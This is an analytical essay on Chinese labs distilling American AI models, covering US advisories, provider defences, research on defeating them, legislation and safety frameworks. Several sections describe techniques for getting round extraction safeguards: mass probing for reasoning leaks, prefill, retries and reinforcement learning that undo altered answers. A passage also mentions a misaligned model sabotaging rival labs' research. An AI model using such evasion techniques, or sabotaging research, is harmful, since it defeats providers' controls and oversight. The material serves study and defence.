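On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

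Unlike Anthropic's reports, the advisory covers OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude. The agencies said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Fable 5 for Kimi K3. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* dates Alibaba's distillation of Claude and GPT-5 to late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter. According to SecureWorld, StepFun, which Anthropic's September report does not name, gave its employees access through shared pools of accounts and spread the work evenly among them. The agencies also accused Chinese companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share (Associated Press, 2026).

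Shared subscriptions are as useful for everyday programming as for collecting training data. The agencies treated them as a way to make distillation cheaper, but some of the developers may just have wanted a better coding assistant, as the engineers at xAI did.

Some of the advisory's evidence is not independent of Anthropic's. For instance, the agencies repeated Anthropic's finding, published in February, that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Other details presumably came from the other American developers or the agencies' own intelligence, but outsiders can't check them from the published findings.

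SecureWorld reports that the agencies linked a campaign against Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and other models to the training of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 and V3 before any of the three named models came out, so answers from those three can't have been used to train the original versions. The agencies may have meant later versions, or combined evidence from different years.

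The release dates also cast doubt on the accusation about Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already made the accusation in July. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds a copyright in a model's answers.

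Xian's reply does not rule out that Moonshot distilled Fable 5. Anthropic had also sold the model for a few days in June, before disabling it for everyone. Two weeks is long enough to collect some answers and use them in a last round of fine-tuning, but too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so Fable can hardly be the main source of K3's abilities. Anthropic's September report gives the government's case little support. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes in detail is Zhipu's.

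The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented this awareness as an inference and gave no direct evidence of state direction.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The agencies described distillation as how Chinese models keep closing the gap without the usual spending on research, computing power and electricity, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more reassuring on the day they published the advisory, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

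Anthropic's findings suggest that Chinese developers do more than imitate, contrary to what Bessent's argument assumes. Alibaba was doing enough architecture research to want Claude's help with it, and a company that relied on copying would not need such research. Zhipu was generating its own tasks and tests. These companies seem to use Claude to speed up a full research programme, and such a programme can in principle overtake the leader.

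Toner told the Senate in April that several other factors are "at least as important" as distillation in explaining how Chinese companies follow so closely. She described their scientists and engineers as innovative and warned against basing policy on the assumption that China's progress rests only on theft. China also has many researchers. A Carnegie Endowment analysis found that 41% of the authors in its sample from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

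Some of the other factors Toner cited are illegitimate. In 2023 an attacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how the company develops its models. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage, largely over secrets about Google's AI chips. In April, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner did not say that Chinese laboratories had benefited from all three thefts. But a rival could learn things from a stolen description of a training method that it could not learn from any number of Claude's answers.

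Toner was speaking before the largest campaigns became public, when Anthropic had disclosed about 16 million exchanges. Its September figures total about 190 million. The increase is a good reason to think distillation matters more than it seemed to in April, but not to accept that it is the "core" of these companies' strategy. If the agencies' evidence is sound, it shows that the practice is widespread, organised and persistent, but they have not published an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without it.

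The word "core" is also vague. Toner notes that developers train frontier models on several trillion words of text. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion tokens, a few per cent of that amount, so Claude's answers would be a supplement by volume. They could still be central to the later stages of training, which use far less data and have a large effect on reasoning and coding. If the agencies meant those stages, they and Toner may disagree less than their words suggest.

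The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June, and none of the six companies in the advisory responded to The Next Web. Xian's post comes closest to a reply, but it defends only one model. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's industry research institute, calling Anthropic's June accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic had not yet accused SenseTime itself.

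China's government has answered more fully. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. This is true, and Musk's admission that xAI partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok supports the charge of a double standard. But the ministry's argument doesn't address the fake accounts or the customers whose data went to Anthropic without their knowledge. The silence and the general denials leave Anthropic's specific findings largely unanswered.

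ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's biggest AI developers, might be a useful comparison. It has reportedly banned its staff from distilling rivals' models, and neither Anthropic's September report nor the advisory names it. If ByteDance enforces the ban and its models still keep pace with Qwen, GLM and Kimi, distillation can't be essential to Chinese progress. If they fall behind on coding and reasoning in particular, the agencies' claim becomes more credible. The comparison would be rough, since ByteDance has different staff, chips and priorities, and its web training data will contain some Claude and ChatGPT answers whatever its policy.

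A better test of Toner's view would come if American developers stopped most unauthorised distillation. If the next generation of Chinese models still arrived on time and about as close to the frontier as before, that view would look right.

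## Attempts to stop unauthorised distillation

A provider can try to stop rivals from training on its model's answers by making the answers less useful as training data, or by finding and closing the accounts that collect them. American developers do both. Changes to the answers usually affect every customer, including honest ones. Closing accounts doesn't affect honest customers if the provider identifies the right accounts, but this is difficult when a rival spreads its activity across thousands of them.

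### Hiding the reasoning

The reasoning trace is often the most valuable part of an answer for training, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now return only a summary of it. Providers have also removed features that made distillation easier. Many have restricted access to token probabilities, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic stopped letting customers write the first words of Claude's reply, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

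Two more defences became public when the source code of Claude Code leaked in March 2026. Anthropic's API adds descriptions of fake tools to the instructions for Claude Code sessions, presumably to corrupt the data of anyone who saves the sessions for training. It also summarises Claude's reasoning between tool calls.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a restriction it calls "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that precede Claude's reasoning. A customer's software normally sends the whole conversation back to the API with each new request, so it can edit earlier parts, and people had often done this to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The restriction probably inconveniences some honest developers, whose tools may shorten or correct old messages to save money. That may be why Anthropic applied it only to new accounts.

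Rivals got past some of these defences. According to Anthropic, one Chinese developer sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that worked. A rival needs only one working technique, and about 12 would have worked even if Anthropic had stopped 99.9% of those tested.

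### Finding the accounts

A single account in a distillation campaign can look normal. Moonshot's accounts, for example, averaged only five or six requests a day. Anthropic therefore looks for metadata and irregular activity that suggest an account belongs to a proxy network, then tries to identify the organisation behind the network so that it can act against all the accounts at once.

Anthropic has also built classifiers to detect extraction in the requests themselves, and it strengthened them when it launched Fable 5. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to an extraction campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. If an account seems to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans users who don't.

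It is hard to be confident that a request is part of a distillation campaign because honest requests are far more common. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day and 3 million of them come from a campaign, roughly Alibaba's peak. A classifier that catches 90% of the campaign and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest requests would flag 2.7 million requests from the campaign and about 5 million from honest customers. Blocking them all would turn away nearly two honest requests for each one from the campaign. Looking at many related requests together should reduce such mistakes, but the provider first has to discover that they are related.

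Closing accounts may only interrupt a campaign, as Alibaba showed when it quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Restricting who can use a model at all seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But few companies can afford to keep their best models from most customers.

Providers can also warn each other. A payment card or internet address that Anthropic has linked to a campaign could help OpenAI recognise the same people. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but it gives few details about what it shares on distillation. It was more specific about a network of fake dating apps in the same report, saying it had told other AI companies how the operators had used those companies' models.

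Such warnings don't help when a rival buys other customers' saved conversations from a vendor, as SenseTime did. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) calls this route "elusive" compared with direct collection.

### Changing the answers

Researchers have also tried to make answers that people can use but student models can't learn from. In DistillGuard, Jiang compared nine such methods, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 7 billion as the student. Some methods paraphrased the teacher's answers, others replaced a share of them with plausible wrong ones, and others cut them short or removed the reasoning. Jiang measured how much each method hurt the student and how much it lowered the teacher's scores, which were a proxy for the quality an honest customer would get.

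| Change to the teacher's answers | Student's maths score | Student's conversation score (out of 10) | Fall in the teacher's maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 8.20 | None |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 8.41 | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 8.10 | 13% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 7.74 | 84% |

Removing the working from answers was the only defence that did much to protect the teacher model, and it helped only in maths. Paraphrasing the answers did not weaken the student model, and it lowered the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12% because the rewriting introduced errors into the code. The test was also easy on the defences, because the student trained on every answer as received, whereas a real rival would at least check the maths answers and discard the wrong ones.

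Jiang concludes that removing a model's reasoning hurts honest users as much as it hurts a rival, but removing it after the model has finished should not change the final answer. If the teacher model's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, the removal process probably lost or garbled most of the final answers too. The student model would then have trained on many bad examples, and the experiment would overstate how well hiding the reasoning protects a model. Commercial providers let the model reason in full and then hide the reasoning, so customers should still get the right answer, although they will find it harder to check.

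### What a rival can do about altered answers

Antidistillation sampling is a subtler method that changes how the teacher picks each token. The provider uses a stand-in for the student to estimate which tokens would make a student trained on them worse, then makes the teacher more likely to choose those tokens. In the original tests, a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 20% lowered the student's by about 40%.

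Libon and colleagues argue that such a figure means little unless the researchers say what the rival can do. They describe a rival by the number of requests it can send (*Q*), the number of different questions it has (*D*), and the features the API offers. In the original tests, the rival was assumed to ask each question once (*Q* = *D*) and train on the raw answers.

Libon and colleagues repeated the tests on 5,231 school maths problems, relaxing these assumptions one at a time. Simply cleaning up the answers, without extra requests, recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When the rival could send twice as many requests as it had questions, the three mildest settings of the defence did almost nothing. When the API let the customer write the start of the reply (the feature Anthropic has removed), a rival with enough requests recovered almost all of the lost accuracy at every setting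 that kept the teacher reasonably accurate.

A provider can't easily prevent the extra requests, because honest customers need them too. If the defence makes a model wrong more often, people will ask again. Libon and colleagues therefore suggest giving the rival in a test the same allowance:

$$Q = D \times \text{average number of tries an honest customer needs}$$

If honest customers need 1.3 tries on average, a rival with 5,231 questions is allowed about 6,800 requests. A stronger defence makes customers retry more often, which increases the rival's allowance. At the stronger settings, this allowance was enough for the student model to recover nearly all of its accuracy.

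Javaheri and colleagues found in September 2026 that a rival can also undo the damage later in training. They trained small Qwen students on answers altered by antidistillation sampling, at levels that cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three students performed worse than one trained on unaltered answers. But after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder levels had almost caught up, and they outperformed a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. The damage lasted only at the 86% level, which would make the teacher almost worthless as a product.

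Spoiled examples can probably still get a student to solve hard problems occasionally, which is all reinforcement learning needs to start from. The same applies to the reasoning summaries that the main providers now rely on. Javaheri and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on summaries and final answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they also had the full reasoning for comparison. After reinforcement learning, the student did about as well with summaries as with full reasoning. (They told all three companies about the results before publishing, and the companies approved.) Anthropic's claim that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training is probably true just after distillation, but in these tests the difference disappeared after reinforcement learning.

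These student models are all small and were tested only on maths, so the result may not hold for a frontier model learning to do long programming tasks. Javaheri and colleagues expect it to hold, since a coding agent's intermediate steps reveal a good deal. A provider could respond by returning no summary, but summaries let customers follow how a model reached its answer and can keep passwords that appear in the full reasoning from leaking.

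### Bad answers for suspects only

If a provider could tell which customers were distilling its model, it could give poor training data to them alone. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, propose changing the style of the model's reasoning for suspect accounts while keeping its final answers mostly correct. The reasoning might digress to an irrelevant problem, include a wrong approach that is later corrected, use a lot of jargon, or take the form of informal notes. The style changes from one request to the next so that the rival can't easily recognise it.

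The provider does this by changing the model's internal state, *x*, as it writes each token:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \lVert x \rVert \hat{v}$$

Here *v̂* is a direction of length 1 that corresponds to the style. Ngo and Chattopadhyay find it by comparing the model's internal states when it answers the same questions normally and in that style. The constant *α* sets the strength of the effect, and multiplying by the size of *x* keeps the effect steady through a long answer. This method takes very little extra computing, whereas antidistillation sampling needs a second model to estimate the harm.

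Student models trained on a mixture of the four styles lost roughly 6% to 12% of their accuracy on two maths tests, with the strongest student losing 6% to 7%. Training on irrelevant digressions alone reduced one student's accuracy by up to 32%, but a single style is easier to spot and remove. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

A more basic weakness is that the provider must first identify most of the rival's requests. The student models did clearly worse only when at least three quarters of their training answers were in an altered style. At half or less, they did about as well as if the provider had done nothing. A rival can also have another model rewrite the answers in plain language. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried this with an open Qwen model, it undid the damage, and the rewritten answers from some of the styles were better training material than the original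 answers because they contained more detail.

Secretly altering answers has one advantage over a ban, because a rival may pay for spoiled answers for months before it notices, whereas a banned rival knows at once that it has to open new accounts. But the September advisory says that Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. A customer the provider wrongly suspected would also get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic planned a similar form of secrecy for Fable 5 but gave it up after researchers objected.

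### What honest customers lose

A mathematician and a rival developer collecting proofs to train its own model both want every step of a proof. Javaheri and colleagues point out that if the provider leaves out some of the steps, the rival has to do more work but the mathematician gets a worse answer. Competition makes this defence hard to sustain, because customers can switch to a model that is easier to use and less well defended.

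The trade-off is better when the provider limits help on a narrow subject that few honest customers need. For example, Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its restrictions on hacking, which most customers would never encounter. A provider can't restrict mathematics or programming in the same way because they are a large part of what it sells.

Defences that analyse many requests together should disrupt honest customers least, and they could also catch rivals that use a model only to grade answers. Javaheri and colleagues think providers currently detect such patterns mainly in hindsight. Anthropic says it blocks sets of requests once it is confident about them, but at least 151 million exchanges with Alibaba got through, either before such blocking or despite it.

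### Chinese developers turn to Gemini

The restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have had an effect. In December 2026, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to distil Google's latest models, according to people with direct knowledge. Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, names the targets as Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. Google DeepMind had noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for these models and was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further defences.

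Google had already described a campaign of 100,000 requests against Gemini in February, according to Lawfare, a website about law and national security. But if developers who used to prefer Claude and GPT are now switching to Gemini, access to those two has probably become more expensive or less reliable.

Switching between Claude and Gemini sets the developers back only by the difference between the two as teachers and the work of adapting their software. That may not be much while several companies sell models of similar quality. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Each provider's defences therefore protect its own models much better than they slow down the rival. To slow the rival,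 all the leading providers would have to tighten access at about the same time, and any provider that didn't would gain customers, including some it might not want.

### Measures in Washington and objections from Beijing

The US government has so far mostly offered information and advice. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum that accused groups, most of them Chinese, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The administration planned to share what it knew with American developers, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold foreign groups accountable, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Lawfare's commentators welcomed the "governmental fist-shaking" but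 doubted it would frighten Chinese laboratories.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory with non-binding recommendations for how organisations can reduce the effect of distillation campaigns. Its most useful part may be its account of how campaigns spread across several providers and cloud services, which no single company could have put together from its own records.

Congress has considered stronger measures. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reported in July that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee without objection. The bill would require the government to publish a list of companies that extract capabilities from American models. Critics objected that it defines the offence largely by breaches of terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between providers, and a provider can rewrite its own at any time,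 so a company could in effect change what leads to federal sanctions. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each listing, and protection for open models and safety research.

These changes would make the law fairer while still covering the campaigns Anthropic described, most of which used fake accounts. They might not cover a company that bought saved conversations from a vendor.

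In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill, so it had apparently not become law by then. Hansen also wanted the government to put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to them. A milder bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

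A new rule on chips may matter more than any of these measures. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced AI chips for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a US licence since 19 November. Although the rule isn't about distillation, developers need chips to fine-tune a student model, and especially for the reinforcement learning that makes altered or summarised answers useful. But a developer with fewer chips also has more reason to buy answers instead of discovering the same methods through expensive training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs, partly to make up for the limits on chips (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

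China has rejected the accusations throughout. Its embassy called the April memorandum's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and in September the government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. So far it has had little to retaliate against, because the measures aimed specifically at distillation are either advice or bills that have not become law.

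AI research automation hardly features in this debate. The usual arguments, in the advisory's summary and in reports of the memorandum and the bills, concern intellectual property, China's military and the loss of safeguards. The agencies do say that distillation greatly shortens Chinese companies' development times, but they present this as a threat to American leadership. Hansen comes closer to the safety concern by arguing that the bill would give the United States time to develop its own models safely. Even so, the argument is about models trained on the answers of American models, and a law against distillation would not stop a laboratory's engineers from using Claude to repair its training system.

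### Engineers who only want working code

Nearly all of these defences are designed for a rival that wants training data. An engineer who asks a model to fix a training script wants a script that runs. Hidden reasoning doesn't prevent this, because the engineer can test the code without knowing how the model arrived at it, and neither does preserved thinking, because the engineer has no reason to tamper with the conversation. The provider could make the code worse, but that would also make its product a bad coding tool.

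Traffic is equally unhelpful for identifying a rival laboratory that uses coding agents in its research. If a laboratory's 500 engineers each gave an agent ten tasks a day, and each task took 50 requests, the laboratory would send 250,000 requests a day, about the daily average that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. But any software company with 500 engineers might send as many requests on similar subjects. The laboratory's engineers also don't need fake accounts if the provider accepts their employer as a customer, as Anthropic has with Google and SpaceX.

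When a provider refuses to serve a company, checking identities and looking for links between accounts can help a little to keep its employees out. These methods are better suited to detecting a pool of thousands of accounts than a few hundred engineers who buy personal subscriptions with their own names and cards. xAI's engineers reportedly continued to use Claude this way after Anthropic blocked the company. A provider could look for employees of rival laboratories among its individual subscribers, but it would have to investigate many ordinary programmers to find them.

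Fable 5's classifiers for frontier model development are an exception because they respond to what the engineer requests, not to signs that someone is collecting answers. However, they do not affect most routine engineering.

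## How safety frameworks treat faster competitors

Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with frontier model development even though its safety framework did not require it to. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards each one requires. The main developers' frameworks cover biological weapons, and most also cover automated AI research. For AI research, they focus on what the developer might do with its own model and what a thief might do with stolen weights. They treat a competitor that speeds up its work with a purchased model mainly as a reason for the developer to relax its own rules.

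These safety frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. A danger that the frameworks leave out may therefore be missing from the laws too.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. A model reaches the policy's threshold for automated research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing more of the research.

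Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as two years of normal progress in one year. If bigger training runs and better methods together normally make AI development nine times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times (nine times nine) more effective. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without AI's help and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly have caused a large part of the increase. The threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress level by offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

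Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. It most fears a thousandfold to ten-billionfold gain within a year, according to the August risk report as Mowshowitz quotes it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this particular model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed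 the threshold, which would mean Anthropic was late to say so.

This threshold poorly detects followers that speed up. Suppose Claude doubled the pace of a laboratory eight months behind Anthropic but did nothing for Anthropic. Claude would still be unable to replace Anthropic's researchers, so the first test would not be met. The second test concerns the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic and METR have judged mainly from Anthropic's own models. Even if they tracked the best models across the whole industry, they would see nothing unusual for eight months, until the follower caught up.

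### Whether a customer can cause the harm

For models that reach the threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that no user or team of users, even one backed by a powerful state, will become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm via their usage of product ...".

Anthropic's policy does not settle whether it covers customers who contribute to a catastrophe only indirectly, as a rival laboratory might. A group that asks a model for help with a nerve agent is plainly trying to cause harm, but a laboratory that asks it to repair a training run harms nobody directly. Any catastrophe would come later, from what the laboratory's finished model does or from a race that the laboratory sped up.

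According to one sentence in Anthropic's policy, developers would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights if a credible safety regime covered the whole industry. This suggests that Anthropic might see a rival as dangerous because it is careless or outside any regime, not simply because it competes with Anthropic. The same reasoning would support selling research help only to careful rivals.

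These are Anthropic's recommendations to the industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other developers don't. For the threshold, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test Claude's alignment systematically, and get better than outside testers at finding jailbreaks. Only the last of these concerns customers, and it wouldn't stop a rival's engineers from getting help with ordinary programming questions, which requires no jailbreak. The policy took effect a month after Fable 5 came out but doesn't mention Fable 5's limits on frontier model development. The executive responsible for the policy must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. That review would be a natural time to ask whether Anthropic should supply Google or SpaceX, but the policy gives no criterion for deciding.

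An early version of Anthropic's policy required protection against distillation attacks even for models at ASL-2, the second of its safety levels. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because models at that level were not yet dangerous enough, though it said distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. The policy now mentions distillation only in the changelog note that records the removal. Yet Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists illicit distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside hacking and the misuse of biology.

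### What Anthropic's risk reports add

Anthropic discusses the problem more openly in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. According to Mowshowitz, the company accepts in the August report's section on "acceleration dynamics" that it speeds up AI development elsewhere. Others distil its models, use Claude in their own AI development, and learn from its research. Anthropic's success also attracts investment to the field. Mowshowitz adds that laboratories push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has affected OpenAI in particular.

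However, this section is separate from the one on automated research, and no threshold or safeguard depends on it. Anthropic weighs the acceleration against the benefits of being a frontier developer, such as setting an example and informing the public, and concludes that the benefits are greater. Mowshowitz sees some merit in this argument but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about it.

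The report also limits the term "distillation attack" to cases where a customer systematically extracts Claude's outputs without authorisation and gets round controls such as regional restrictions. If SpaceX trained Grok on answers it had collected through its legitimate account, it would break its contract but arguably would not be carrying out an attack under this definition, though the effect on the pace of AI development could be the same.

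In the same reports, Anthropic also considers rival developers as possible victims of Claude. In February, it listed eight ways a model with bad goals could raise the risk of catastrophe, one of which was sabotaging research at other well-resourced AI developers. In August, it judged that catastrophic harm from misalignment was less likely to come from external use than from internal use. So Anthropic has looked more closely at the risk of Claude secretly doing bad work for a competitor than at the effects of Claude doing good work for one.

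### When a rival's progress loosens the rules

As GovAI describes, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and some of its commitments now depend on what its competitors do. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

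If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If competitors have such models or soon will, and all of them can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

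A faster follower weakens the first two commitments. Anthropic would probably have to wait for a strong safety argument if it had an eight-month lead, but probably not if it had a six-week lead, although the policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant". The promise to match others' precautions is also fragile, because its condition fails if one competitor has poor safeguards, even if four others have excellent ones. A customer that uses Claude to catch up can therefore release Anthropic from an obligation to slow down.

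For now this effect may be small, because OpenAI already has comparable models and Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence of a long lead. Anthropic also stresses that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. But that freedom gives much less assurance than a promise to pause would, especially when a competitor is close behind.

Anthropic may also defend a decision to go ahead by arguing that its own models add little to the existing risk, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If industry-wide risk is high and this argument plays a major role, Anthropic must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. These checks are sensible because any developer could use the same argument to justify going ahead.

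The policy describes the background as the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but the analysis it requires need not separate out the risks Anthropic could have avoided. Suppose that five developers have a dangerous capability and that two of them acquired it months early with Claude's help. Anthropic could have avoided part of that background risk by refusing to serve those two. On a strict reading, it should count that part as its own contribution rather than as background. I know of nothing in the policy's wording that would prevent this.

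### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which could be shown by an AI agent better than any human research scientist, or by developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Like Anthropic, OpenAI mostly measures the effect on its own researchers and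 models.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that a High rating in biology or hacking triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse by outside users. A High rating in self-improvement triggers only the security controls. These would stop a rival from stealing a model that is as useful as a mid-career research engineer. OpenAI could therefore still sell the rival access to that model without limiting what its staff ask the model to do.

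Outside checks are also weaker for self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and hacking, but not in self-improvement. It also criticises OpenAI for never defining a "superhuman research-scientist", although the Critical level depends on that term.

OpenAI's framework lets the company "adjust" its requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that this could extend even to a model with "critical risk". To make an adjustment, OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's release happened, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

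Under this clause, if a rival trained a model on GPT's answers and released it without safeguards, OpenAI could cite that model as grounds for lowering its own safeguards. This would apply even if OpenAI's own sales of API access had helped create the rival's model. Nobody has accused OpenAI of using the clause this way, and its conditions would make doing so awkward.

### Google and the other developers

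Google DeepMind comes closest to naming the danger of a faster rival. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described the risk as misuse of models that can speed up AI progress to destabilising levels, which might lead to others acquiring powerful models unsafely. This description covers customers as well as people who steal a model. In September 2025, Google added reviews of large-scale internal use. It also warns that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, a milder version of Anthropic's argument about acting alone.

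| Framework | AI research threshold | What it triggers for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI could replace all its researchers, or AI progress doubles | A recommended argument that no "user or team of users" will become much likelier to cause catastrophe |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: a research engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | No limits at High; response to Critical not yet specified |
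| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI | A safety review before release |
| Amazon (February 2025) | AI could replace human researchers and fully automate frontier development | Safeguards before release, with none specific to AI research |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | AI completes expert-level tasks alone, including AI research | Safeguards before release that depend on the level of risk |
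| Meta (February 2025) | None | None |
| xAI (August 2025) | None | None |

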